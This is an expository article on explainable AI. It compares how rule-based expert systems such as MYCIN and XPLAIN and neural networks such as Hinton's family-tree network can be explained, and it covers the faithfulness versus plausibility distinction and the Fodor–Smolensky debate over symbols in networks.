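# Explainable AI and the two traditions of machine reasoning: logic and neural networks

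## Two ways for a machine to reason, and what it means to explain each

Explainable AI is the study of how to explain to people why a computer system gave a particular output. How hard this is depends largely on how the system reasons, and engineers have built reasoning machines in two main ways. A symbolic, or logic-based, system applies explicit rules to symbols that each stand for something, such as "this applicant missed a payment". A neural network, also called a connectionist system, passes numbers through many simple connected units. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the strengths of the connections, which are called weights. A symbolic system can record its steps in a form that people can read. A network's steps are sums and products, and most methods of explainable AI are meant to turn these into something a person can follow.

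A simple loan decision can illustrate both ways of reasoning. Suppose a lender checks each application for three warning signs: a missed payment in the last year (a), debts above half of yearly income (b), and a job held for less than six months (c). Each sign is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The lender refuses the loan when at least two signs are present.

### The decision as rules and as a sum

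A symbolic system has a store of facts, a set of if-then rules, and an inference procedure that applies the rules to the facts. A programmer could write the lender's policy as three rules:

- Rule 1: if a and b, then refuse.
- Rule 2: if a and c, then refuse.
- Rule 3: if b and c, then refuse.

An applicant has missed a payment and has heavy debts, but has held the same job for years, so a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0. The store holds the facts a and b, though b would probably come from an earlier rule that compares two figures on the application form. The inference procedure searches for a rule whose conditions are all in the store, finds Rule 1, and adds "refuse" to the facts. Rules 2 and 3 both require c, so they do not fire. In a larger system, the new fact might satisfy the conditions of further rules, and the procedure would repeat until no rule added a new fact. The program can record each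 rule as it fires, producing a trace. Here the trace has one line, "Rule 1 fired because of a and b." Expert systems, the rule-based advisers of the 1970s, built their explanations from such traces.

The same policy fits into a single unit of a neural network. A unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products and compares the sum with a threshold. Give each of the three inputs a weight of 2 and set the threshold at 3, and the unit outputs 1, meaning "refuse", when 2a + 2b + 2c exceeds 3. For the same applicant the sum is 2 + 2 + 0 = 4, which exceeds 3, so the unit outputs 1. There are only eight possible combinations of signs, and this two-of-three unit agrees with the rules on all of them:

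| Warning signs present | Sum in the unit | Output of the unit | Rules that fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | None |
| One | 2 | 0 | None |
| Two | 4 | 1 | The one rule for that pair |
| Three | 6 | 1 | All three could |

The rules and the unit therefore compute the same function, so nobody could tell from the applications and decisions alone which one the lender uses. But only the rule program produces a reason along with its answer. Its trace includes a missed payment and heavy debts, while the unit's calculation contains the numbers 4 and 1.

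With three weights this is hardly a problem, since it is easy to see that two signs carry the sum past 3 and one does not. Useful networks are far larger, and their units are arranged in layers, with each layer's outputs serving as the next layer's inputs. Nobody chooses their weights, which come from training, usually by gradient descent. The weights start at random values. The training program feeds in an example with a known right answer, measures the error in the network's output, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over many examples. For this to work, each unit's output must change gradually with the sum instead of switching at a hard threshold. Training on the lender's past decisions could just as well produce weights of 2.1, 1.9 and 2.4, which give the same eight answers at a threshold of 3, and the extra 0.1 in the first weight would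 have no particular meaning.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that researchers with access to a network can read every weight exactly, repeat every computation and change any number, and still not understand how the network does its task. One reason is that knowledge in a large network is spread across many weights. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single unit often responds strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated to a human observer. A concept also often corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units. So a large lending network may have no unit, let alone a weight, that stands only for "missed payment".

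### What counts as an explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi follow a long line of philosophers of science in treating an explanation as an answer to a "why" question. But Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) complain in *Position* that the field has no consensus on what an explanation is. They used a language model to review 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, and only 11% formally defined what the explanations were meant to achieve. That figure is approximate, because the model's answers matched the researchers' own in 88% of a small sample. As a working definition, an explanation is an account, in terms its reader can follow, of why a system gave the output or outputs it did.

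A local explanation covers one decision. For the applicant above, it might be that the lender refused because of the missed payment and the debts, and that the length of employment made no difference. A global explanation, such as "any two of the three signs lead to refusal", covers the whole model. Someone can have a true local explanation of every decision they have seen and still be unable to predict the next one.

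Explanations also differ in where they come from. The rule program writes its trace while it runs. A post hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied to a model that has already been trained. Many such methods produce an attribution, a score for each input feature that is meant to measure how much the feature contributed to one output. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, 24 of whom had used methods of this kind. Because a post hoc explanation is produced separately from the model's own computation, it can be wrong about the model.

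### Convincing explanations and true ones

An explanation that is wrong about the model may still convince people. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper on systems that process language, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) took the terms plausibility and faithfulness from earlier work and argued that researchers must stop conflating them. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning that actually produced the model's output. Either can occur without the other. Their clearest example is a text generator that developers train on explanations written by humans and then attach to a model to justify its decisions. The generator will produce text that resembles people's justifications for such decisions, but nothing in how it is built ties that text to what the model did.

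They add a thought experiment about a system that highlights parts of a text as the supposed grounds for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust answers with sensible-looking highlights and reject the others, and they would make better decisions than they would without the highlights. Yet every highlight would misrepresent the model's reasoning, so an explanation's usefulness is not evidence that it is faithful.

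Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to test whether an explanation is faithful to a model's reasoning, because people who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Practice is less strict. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 15 of the 34 respondents checked explanations against expert knowledge, which by this argument measures plausibility, and 8 either did not evaluate faithfulness or assumed it. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive but false explanation. An implausible explanation would at least have made the judge wary.

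They also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies the model, so it loses information and will differ from the model on some inputs. A critic who looks for a counterexample will nearly always find one. They want researchers instead to measure how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, and then ask whether that is faithful enough for the purpose.

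### True of the outputs, true of the steps

"The reasoning that actually produced the output" can mean two things. An explanation is faithful to behaviour if it correctly describes how the system's outputs depend on its inputs, whatever happens inside. It is faithful to process if it correctly describes the internal steps that produced the output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call these behavioural and explanatory faithfulness, and define the second so that researchers can test for it. An explanation written as a step-by-step procedure is faithful in this sense to the extent that its intermediate values closely match the network's, layer by layer, over a given range of inputs.

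For example, the lender's Rules 1, 2 and 3 could be offered as an explanation of the two-of-three unit: "it refuses because it checks the three pairs of signs and finds one complete." This explanation matches the unit's behaviour on all eight inputs, but it is false as an account of the process, because the unit never checks a pair. For a = 1, b = 1, c = 0, the pair-checking procedure produces the intermediate results yes, no, no, while the unit produces the number 4. A faithful account of the process would be that the unit adds up the signs with equal weight and compares the total with a threshold.

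The pair-checking explanation would be true of a different network, one with three units in its first layer. The first unit outputs 1 when 2a + 2b exceeds 3, the second when 2a + 2c exceeds 3, and the third when 2b + 2c exceeds 3. A final unit outputs 1 if any of them does. This network gives the same eight answers as the single unit, but it does so by checking pairs. The same explanation is therefore faithful to the process of one network and unfaithful to that of the other, although no test of inputs and outputs could tell the two networks apart.

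Jacovi and Goldberg found that many existing tests of faithfulness rest on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They state this assumption without defending it. A simpler stand-in for a network has high fidelity if it gives the same output as the network on nearly all cases. If the assumption held, high fidelity would be good evidence about the network's steps. The two lending networks show that it fails in one direction, because identical predictions can come from different steps. The other direction, that the same steps produce the same predictions, is safer. A complete account of the steps that yields the wrong outputs must be wrong about the steps too, so a test of behaviour can refute a claim about process but cannot establish it.

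Trained networks show the same thing. In the preprint *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small networks to read a string of binary digits and track whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then replaced the activity of chosen units with activity recorded on a different string and checked whether the output followed that other string, as it should if those units carry the running answer. The smallest set that passed this test more than 90% of the time had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. These counts depend on the 90% threshold, and set size is a crude measure of method, but perfect accuracy clearly did not determine how the networks worked inside. He and colleagues also built two tiny networks, one with feedback loops and one without, whose outputs depend on their inputs in exactly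 the same way when the output is read. No number of input-output trials can tell them apart, but recording a single internal unit can do so with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

Examining a network's internals may still yield more than one explanation of its behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments in which several different parts of one network could each reproduce the behaviour under study, and several different algorithms fitted the network's internal states. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, by contrast, hold that there is one correct underlying explanation. Some of this disagreement probably comes from how strict the criterion is, since requiring a match at every layer rules out more candidates than requiring a match only in outputs. Even so, whether an explanation is "faithful to process" depends on the stated test, and several incompatible explanations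 may pass a weak one.

### Who needs which

The applicant who wants to contest the refusal needs an explanation that is faithful to behaviour. If the lender's letter names the missed payment and the debts, then clearing either one must change the answer. The applicant doesn't need to know whether the machine added or matched pairs. An engineer debugging the system needs an explanation that is faithful to the steps. Suppose the lender decides that a missed payment and heavy debts should no longer be enough for a refusal. In the rule program, the engineer deletes Rule 1. The single unit has no part that corresponds to Rule 1, and an engineer who believed that it checks pairs might lower the weight on a from 2 to 1. That would let this applicant through, but also anyone whose only two signs are a missed payment and a new job, because 1 + 2 does not exceed 3. People who rely on the system for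 cases unlike those it was tested on also have reason to care about the steps. As Barez and colleagues point out, two models with identical behaviour may work in radically different ways, one using features that hold up in new conditions and the other using a shortcut that does not.

Both kinds of faithfulness concern the model, not the world. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly accurate predictor does not reveal how the predicted outcome comes about. A lender may learn beyond doubt that its network gives applicants a worse score for having a new job, and that the network predicts defaults well. To find out whether new jobs cause people to default, the lender would still have to study borrowers.

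## Expert systems that explained themselves, from the 1970s

The lender's three rules and their one-line trace make up a very small expert system. Doctors and computer scientists at Stanford University began work on a much larger one, MYCIN, in 1972. It advised on antibiotics for infections of the blood and later for meningitis, often before a laboratory had identified the organism responsible. It had 200 rules at first and almost 500 by 1978. Its designers made it able to explain its advice from the start, because they expected doctors to reject advice they could not question. *Explanation as a Topic* reports that, almost ten years later, 200 physicians in a survey ranked good explanations first among the requirements for such a system.

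### Working backwards from a goal

The lender's program starts from the facts and draws the conclusions they allow. MYCIN started from a question and looked for facts that would settle it, a method called backward chaining. In *Details of the Consultation System*, Shortliffe describes a whole consultation as an attempt to apply one rule, Rule 092, to the patient. Under this rule, roughly, if an organism needs treatment and the program has considered organisms that the cultures may have missed, the program should list the drugs that might work and choose the best.

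The program starts with no information on whether any organism needs treatment, so its goal is to find out. It looks up the relevant rules and finds Rule 090, under which organisms associated with significant disease need treatment. Its next goal is to establish whether the organism is significant. Under Rule 038, an organism from a normally sterile part of the body is probably significant, so the program needs the source of the sample. No rule can infer this, so the program prompts the doctor for it.

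Every question therefore comes from a rule that the program is trying in order to reach some goal. For laboratory results, it asks the doctor first and tries its rules only if the doctor doesn't know. For anything a doctor would also have to infer, such as whether an organism is a contaminant, it tries its rules first. When one condition of a rule fails, the program drops the rule without asking about the remaining conditions.

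Medical rules have exceptions, so each conclusion carries a certainty factor, a number from −1 (definitely false) to +1 (definitely true). The expert who supplied the rule chose its value. Rule 037, in the version that Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, use as their example, has four conditions:

- the organism is Gram-negative (the result of a staining test);
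- it is rod-shaped;
- it is facultative, meaning that it can grow with or without oxygen;
- the patient did not catch the infection in hospital.

If all four hold, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria. Suppose the third condition has certainty 0.8 and the others have certainty 1. The program takes the lowest value, 0.8, as the certainty that all four hold, and multiplies it by the rule's own 0.8 to get 0.64. If another rule contributes 0.5 towards the same conclusion, the program combines the two values x and y as x + y(1 − x), which closes half of the remaining gap to 1 and gives 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.82.

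### WHY and HOW

As it runs, MYCIN builds a record that Scott and colleagues call the history tree. Each entry is a goal, together with the question or the rules that the program used to pursue it, and a note of which rules succeeded and why the others failed. When a condition in a rule creates a new goal, that goal goes underneath the one the rule was serving. In simplified form, part of one tree looks like this:

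- Goal: the identity of the organism. Rule 009 failed, Rule 003 succeeded.
  - Goal: its Gram stain. Question 11 to the doctor.
  - Goal: its category, or family. Rule 037 succeeded.
    - Goal: whether the infection is hospital-acquired. Question 15 to the doctor.

In the example, the program asks in question 15 whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. Instead of answering, the doctor types WHY. The program finds the goal behind the question, moves one level up the tree, and prints the rule that joins the two levels. It explains that the answer will help determine the organism's category, then lists the three conditions of Rule 037 already established, the one still open, and the conclusion that would follow. When the doctor types WHY again, the program moves up another level and explains that it needs the category to determine the organism's identity using Rule 003.

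HOW goes down the tree. When the doctor asks how the program established that the organism is facultative, the program looks up that goal and prints the source of that conclusion, Rule 027, which gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic (growing only without oxygen). If the doctor asks the same about the Gram stain, the program finds a question under that goal instead of a rule and prints "You said so [question 11]."

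Scott and colleagues could generate this text automatically because the experts' rules all used a library of 60 building blocks, each with an English template. If someone edits a rule, its explanation changes too. When a programmer instead writes explanations in advance and stores them beside the code, either can change without the other. The tree also records rules that failed. After one consultation, a user asked whether the program had considered that the patient might be taking steroids. The program named the rule that could have used this fact and reported that the relevant condition was already known to be false.

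These answers are faithful to the process in that they cite the rules that ran. But the explanation routines did not read the inference procedure's code. Programmers wrote their own understanding of that procedure into the routines and had to keep the routines consistent with it. The trace also covered only the rules. MYCIN's drug selection was at first ordinary program code, which the explanation routines could not reach, so they could justify a diagnosis more fully than the resulting prescription.

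### A blinded test of the advice

In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, first published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1979, Yu, Fagan and colleagues at Stanford tested whether MYCIN's prescriptions were good. In an earlier trial, the judges had known which advice came from the program and had disagreed about the best treatment. For the new trial, a physician who did not know MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases of meningitis from a county hospital. The ten had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial cases.

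Five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident, a medical student and MYCIN each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The treatment the patients had actually received made a tenth set. Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then judged the prescriptions in random order and a standard format, without knowing that one prescriber was a computer. Each judge first wrote their own recommendation, then marked every prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. "Acceptable" in the table covers the first two marks.

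| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, of 80 | Cases acceptable to most judges, of 10 | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Specialist 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Specialist 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Specialist 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
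| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Specialist 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, but its lead was only two ratings out of 80, and the trial covered only ten cases. The result is much stronger evidence that MYCIN prescribed about as well as the specialists than that it surpassed them. All the scores were low, partly because the judges disagreed with one another. In one case, MYCIN and four of the judges prescribed penicillin alone, but the other four judges rated this unacceptable because they would have added a second drug. The judges saw only the prescriptions, so the trial did not test MYCIN's explanations.

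### True traces that explained little

Clancey, a member of the MYCIN team, tried to turn its rules into GUIDON, a program for tutoring medical students. The students needed to understand the rules, but he found that MYCIN contained almost nothing that would help them. His *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an analysis first published in 1983, gives the example of a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to patients under 8 years old. The reason is that the drug binds to growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth. The rule doesn't include this reason, and the program never needed it. A doctor who asked HOW MYCIN had ruled out tetracycline could get back only the rule and the child's age. Even a faithful trace like this would not help if the child were dangerously ill and no other drug would work, because the doctor would want to know that the danger was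 stained teeth, not death.

Wallis and Shortliffe make the same complaint about a rule that pairs two antibiotics, carbenicillin and an aminoglycoside, without mentioning that each strengthens the other's effect. Clancey found that the certainty factors in rules about causes generally combined the strength of the evidence with the importance of considering a diagnosis when choosing treatment, so a doctor who saw a factor of 0.8 could not tell how much each contributed.

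He also found medical strategy in the order of a rule's conditions. One rule checked that the patient was over 17 before it checked for alcoholism, so that the program never asked whether a small child drank. The trace listed both conditions without showing that the first was a screen for the second. The order of the rules mattered too, since the program tried them by number, and they were numbered in the order someone had typed them in. If a doctor wanted to know why the program asked about alcoholism before steroids, the true answer was that Rule 535 came before Rule 543, which described the process accurately but gave no medical reason.

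Clancey argued against writing the missing causes into the rules as extra steps. In an infection, the organism enters the body, travels, multiplies and produces symptoms, but doctors can seldom observe most of these stages, and they often infer the point of entry from the diagnosis. A program that had to establish each stage in turn would diagnose badly. Experts go straight from evidence to likely causes, and many could not justify their rules when he asked. The knowledge needed to understand a rule is therefore largely separate from the knowledge that makes it work. Clancey describes a small program that explained MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis by relating each one to the course of an infection. Its explanations described how people fall ill, through steps that MYCIN had not computed.

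Swartout, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found the same gap in a program that set doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose useful dose is close to a poisonous one. The program could describe its steps but not justify them. In 1979 he had medical students and doctors run it and ask questions aloud. When one asked why the program recommended reducing the dose temporarily, Swartout had to explain that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to the drug.

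Even an accurate description of a program's steps could mislead. *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (Swartout, 1981) prints the trace of a check for an underactive thyroid. The program added the condition to one list, removed it from another, set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67, and added the condition to a third list. Three of these steps are bookkeeping, and a doctor has to guess from the other one that the program is about to cut the dose by a third.

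Swartout's remedy was a system called XPLAIN, which he described in a further article, *XPLAIN* (1983). He reasoned that programmers know the justification for a program while they write it, but that this justification is then lost because the finished code runs without it. He therefore had a second program write the digitalis adviser and record how it did so. This second program drew on a store of medical facts, such as that raised calcium makes the heart more prone to disturbance, and a store of general principles for treatment. It started with an abstract goal and broke it into smaller ones until it reached executable steps. When a doctor questioned a step, XPLAIN looked it up in the record and could cite the fact and the principle that led to it.

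An XPLAIN justification is faithful to the derivation of the program, which a trace leaves out. But someone must write down the facts and principles in full, and the method cannot justify a program that people wrote by hand without such a record. Swartout regenerated major portions of the old adviser and set aside several hard problems of automatic programming, including recovery from dead ends. Looking back in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) doubted that a rule has one objective justification. People can give many rationales for or against a rule, depending on how they use it.

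### Explanations built apart from the trace

Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive Expert System Explanation*, dropped the assumption that an explanation should follow the program's steps. They argued that explanations made from traces of those steps suit the engineers who maintain a system far better than its users. After solving a problem, a human expert reorganises the case into an argument from the evidence to the answer, leaving out some of the false starts and guesses and often adding supporting facts that played no part in finding the answer. Wick and Thompson treated constructing such an argument as a problem-solving task of its own, and built a separate explainer with its own knowledge of the subject.

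In the terms of the previous section, a reconstructive explanation is post hoc. It may be a sound argument for the conclusion but a false account of how the program reached it. The conflict between faithful and understandable explanations is therefore older than the methods for explaining networks, and it arose even in systems whose every step people could read. A program's steps are suited to finding an answer, but a reader needs them in a different order, with some left out and with reasons the program never used. Expert systems still had a readable trace, which networks lack, so an engineer who doubted a reconstruction could check it against the trace.

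### When there are too many rules

Size also makes rule-based systems harder to understand. Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that rules and decision trees are not inherently readable. In one sense, a model is transparent if a person can work through all of it in a reasonable time, and by that standard a long rule list or a deep tree may be less transparent than a small network.

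Whether a symbolic system is readable depends on its length and vocabulary, not just on its being symbolic. With three warning signs and a limit of two, the lender's policy takes three rules. With twenty signs and a limit of ten, rules of the same form must list every possible group of ten, which makes 184,756 rules. A single unit with twenty weights of 2 and a threshold of 19 gives the same decisions, and it is easy to see that it counts the signs. The comparison is a little unfair, since a rule language that allowed "at least ten of these" would need only one line.

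A long list of rules is less of a problem when explaining a single decision. Each refusal needs only one of the 184,756 rules to justify it, and a reader can check that rule's ten conditions. MYCIN's user could likewise follow one chain of reasoning without knowing the rest of the system's hundreds of rules. But the user loses the global explanation. Even the explanation of a single answer can be too long for anyone to read, as some machine-made proofs are. Later researchers trained programs to produce rule lists short enough to understand as a whole.

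### Why hand-written rules lost ground

Expert systems declined mainly because they took a lot of work to build and were limited in what they could do. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, seems to have coined the name "knowledge engineering" for putting an expert's knowledge into a program, according to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*. An engineer had to get each rule from a specialist, encode it and test it on cases. This was so slow that researchers came to call it the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck. Clancey had found that specialists often could not explain the reasoning behind their own rules.

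MYCIN's rules were independent in principle, so that new ones could easily be added, but in practice they interfered with each other. One expert would look for the skin lesions typical of *Pseudomonas* only if he already suspected that bacterium, so the programmers had to add a special mechanism to delay his rule until all the ordinary rules about an organism's identity had run. Clancey recalled the effort between 1975 and 1977 that went into generating and testing versions of a single structure, which related a patient's cultures and organisms. The work continued after that, and Yu and colleagues credited part of MYCIN's success to frequent updates from recent journals. All this made MYCIN competent in one area of medicine. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, observed that such programs generally had less breadth and flexibility than human experts, and that critics blamed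 them for raising unrealistic expectations.

Perception was a harder limit. Rule 037 requires the organism to be a Gram-negative rod, and MYCIN asked the user for this information, which someone had found by looking through a microscope. A technician can recognise a rod-shaped bacterium immediately, but nobody has a usable set of if-then rules for getting from the brightness of thousands of points in an image to the word "rod". Interviewing the technician won't produce one, because the technician can't put the skill into words. A neural network can learn the skill from images that people have already labelled. After training, the engineer has weights that recognise rods, but no history tree that shows how they do it.

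## The dispute over symbols in neural networks, from 1986

A network that recognises rods must contain something that serves the same purpose as the rules nobody could write. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist then at Carnegie Mellon University, trained a network small enough for him to examine what that might be. Researchers soon disputed whether such a network could contain symbols. The answer affects how fully people can explain a network in rules.

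### Two families and six units

Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, trained a neural network on facts about two invented families, one English and one Italian, with twelve people in each. The family trees have the same shape, so every English person has an Italian counterpart. The two trees contain 104 facts, each linking one person to another by one of twelve relationships. Given "Colin" and "aunt", for example, the network should switch on the output units for both of Colin's aunts.

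Each of the 24 people has one input unit, so nothing in the input indicates that any two people are alike. These 24 units feed a group of six, which is too few for each person to have their own unit, so the network has to represent each person as a pattern of activity across the group. This is called a distributed representation, in which each concept is a pattern over many units and each unit takes part in many patterns. The relationships feed a separate group of six units. Both groups feed a layer of twelve units, followed by a layer of six and then 24 output units, one per person.

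Hinton trained the network on 100 of the facts, going through them 1,500 times. He used backpropagation, which works backwards from the error at the output to calculate how changing each weight would affect that error. By the end, the network answered all 100 correctly.

He then examined the weights from the 24 people to the group of six units. One unit mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded a person's generation, with an intermediate level of activity for the middle generation, and another encoded the branch of the family. The network learned these features without being given them, because they make the facts easier to express. A husband in these trees belongs to the same generation as his wife, so a single unit that combines "oldest generation" with "husband" can help to answer many questions. Hinton called this a micro-inference.

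None of the six units encoded a person's sex, which Hinton found surprising at first. The first person's sex was probably unnecessary because words such as "aunt" and "nephew" already determine the sex of the answer. Someone guessing the network's features from knowledge of families would probably have included sex.

Hinton tested two separately trained copies of the network on the four facts he had held back. One got all four right, and the other got three right. Eight answers is a very small sample, but the network could not have found the right ones by matching people who had appeared together in training, because the pairs in the test never had. It also tended slightly to activate the right person's counterpart in the other family, which suggests that it used what the two trees had in common.

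The units were unusually easy to interpret because Hinton knew every possible input and had shrunk all the weights slightly after each update, so that only the useful ones stayed large. Even so, he described clear features for only three of the six.

### The argument from systematicity

Generation and nationality look like concepts, so it is tempting to conclude that the network had learned symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), argued that this would be a mistake. They were writing about the human mind, and wanted to know whether it could be a network at the level where psychology describes it. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

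1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. The only available explanation is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements, and that mental processes respond to the arrangement.
3. The representations in a network have no such parts. One node can excite or inhibit another, but it cannot contain it.
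4. Engineers could build a network that carries out a symbolic system. The symbols would then explain the thinking, and the network would only be the hardware.
5. So networks either fail to explain thought or add nothing to a symbolic theory of it.

For the first step, they compared knowing a language with memorising a phrase book. Someone could memorise the phrase for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. No native speaker has this gap. They were prepared to bet that animals are systematic too. If so, an animal that can learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle can also learn to pick the one in which the triangle is larger.

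The second and third steps depend on what "part" means. Fodor and Pylyshyn imagined a machine that writes P whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on its tape. Given "A and B", it writes "A", which is literally a part of the longer expression, and the same rule works for any two expressions, however long. A network can make the same inference if a node labelled "A and B" excites a node labelled "A". But the second node is not a part of the first, and the connection between them doesn't help the network infer "C" from "C and D". Swapping the labels would not change how the network runs.

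In their view, spreading each node over many units does not help. A pattern over a thousand units has a thousand physical pieces, but it has parts in the relevant sense only if some of those pieces are themselves representations.

They applied this to Hinton's proposal that separate units stand for John as the one who acts and John as the one acted upon. Nothing connects the two, so a system could have one without the other, and the proposal would not explain why people always have both. Hinton had already admitted that it was unclear how such a system would identify the John who hit Mary as the John whom Mary divorced. He suggested adding a single standard representation of each person and a mechanism for translating it into each role.

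Several critics attacked the third step. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, replied that researchers had made many attempts to build structured representations into networks, so structure could not be what divided the two sides. But this reply does not answer the fourth step, and a network that succeeded by implementing symbols would support Fodor and Pylyshyn's view.

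### Symbols as an approximation

In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) rejected the choice between networks that have no symbols and networks that merely implement them. He agreed that a symbolic program is a good model of someone consciously following rules. His subject was intuition, in which he included perception, fluent speech and most other skilled performance. He hypothesized that intuition can be described exactly and completely only at the level of individual units and their numerical activity. On this view, a description in terms of concepts and rules will always be incomplete, informal or approximate.

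He compared this to physics. Newton's laws describe large objects well, but they are an approximation of quantum mechanics, and physicists can work out when the approximation will fail. Symbolic theories would approximate networks in the same way. John McCarthy, one of the founders of logic-based AI, was open to the idea. In *Epistemological Challenges for Connectionism* (1987), a draft commentary on Smolensky's article, he considered it well worth exploring whether the symbolic level was not self-sufficient.

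Smolensky's example of an approximate symbol is coffee. Subtracting the pattern of activity for a cup without coffee from the pattern for a cup with coffee leaves features such as a hot liquid, a burnt smell, and a brown liquid touching porcelain. These features represent coffee only as it appears in a cup. The same subtraction with a can, or with a man who has drunk some coffee, gives a different pattern. The patterns overlap enough for the network to treat them alike most of the time, but no single pattern recurs in every context the way the word "coffee" does.

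He also described a working network that answered questions about one simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if a resistor increases. Its designers had set the weights by hand. Some units represented changes in current, voltage and resistance, and others each represented one combination of changes that physics permits. Ohm's law was spread over many of these units. Given a well-posed question and unlimited time, the network provably reached the right answer, as if it had the law written inside it. It settled the parts of the answer in nearly the same order as a rule-based program would. When the question was contradictory or time was short, it satisfied as many constraints as it could, and its answer could break Ohm's law.

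Smolensky was explaining a research programme and did not claim to have shown it was correct. He thought it far from clear that networks had enough computational power for high-level tasks.

### Binding a filler to a role

The coffee example does not solve the problem of John and the girl. If a network represents a thought by adding the patterns of everything in it, "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John" have the same representation. Smolensky's solution was the tensor product, which multiplies the pattern for each role by the pattern for its filler (whatever occupies the role).

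Suppose that John is (2, 1) and the girl is (1, 3). The role of lover is (1, 1) and the role of loved one is (1, −1). To bind a filler to a role, multiply each number in the filler by each number in the role. This gives a grid of four numbers, with one row for each number in the filler:

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| John as lover | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| The girl as loved one | 1, −1 | 3, −3 |
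| Sum: John loves the girl | 3, 1 | 4, −2 |
| The girl as lover | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
| John as loved one | 2, −2 | 1, −1 |
| Sum: the girl loves John | 3, −1 | 4, 2 |

The activity of four units can hold either sum. To find the lover in the first sum, multiply each row by the lover role entry by entry, add the products, and divide by 2 (the role's product with itself). The first row gives (3 + 1)/2 = 2 and the second gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1, and (2, 1) is the pattern for John. The loved-one role gives (3 − 1)/2 = 1 and (4 + 2)/2 = 3, the pattern for the girl. Both thoughts use the same patterns for John and the girl, so a network that can build and read one can do the same with the other.

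The answers are exact because the two roles are at right angles (1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0). If the role of loved one were (1, −0.8), the same calculation would give (2.1, 1.3) for the lover, which is John plus a tenth of the girl. With two roles, different readout weights could still remove the error. If there are more roles than numbers in each role pattern, no fixed readout can recover every filler exactly. Size is also a difficulty, because fillers and roles of 100 numbers each need 10,000 units, and placing one structure inside another multiplies that number again.

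In 1990 Fodor and the philosopher Brian McLaughlin objected that the parts of such a sum are not actually present in the network. When the tape machine writes "A and B", it also writes "A". But when four units hold 3, 1, 4 and −2, none of them holds the 2 and the 1 that stand for John, and they argued that only the units' actual activity can cause anything. They also pointed out that a designer could just as easily wire a network to represent one thought without the other. Tensor products therefore show that a network can be systematic but don't explain why minds have to be, which is what Fodor and McLaughlin wanted to know.

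### What each side implies for explanation

Fodor and Pylyshyn counted a system as symbolic only if the structure of its symbols causes its behaviour. If a network implements such a system, it has a symbolic explanation that is faithful to process, and the task is to find it. The three-unit lending network, which checks pairs of warning signs, is an example. Finding such an explanation for a large network could still be very hard, and someone would have to show that the proposed symbols cause the network's behaviour. Fodor and Pylyshyn's point about labels applies here too. Calling one of Hinton's units "generation" adds nothing to the network, and the name is right only if the unit affects later layers as a person's generation should.

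If Smolensky was right, every symbolic explanation of an intuitive skill is incomplete. "It applies Ohm's law" is faithful to the circuit network's behaviour when the question is well-posed and the network has enough time, but not to the process that produces that behaviour. When the question is ill-posed or time is short, the explanation is not faithful to the behaviour either. It can still be useful if it comes with a statement of when it holds, and Smolensky considered working out those conditions an important part of the theory.

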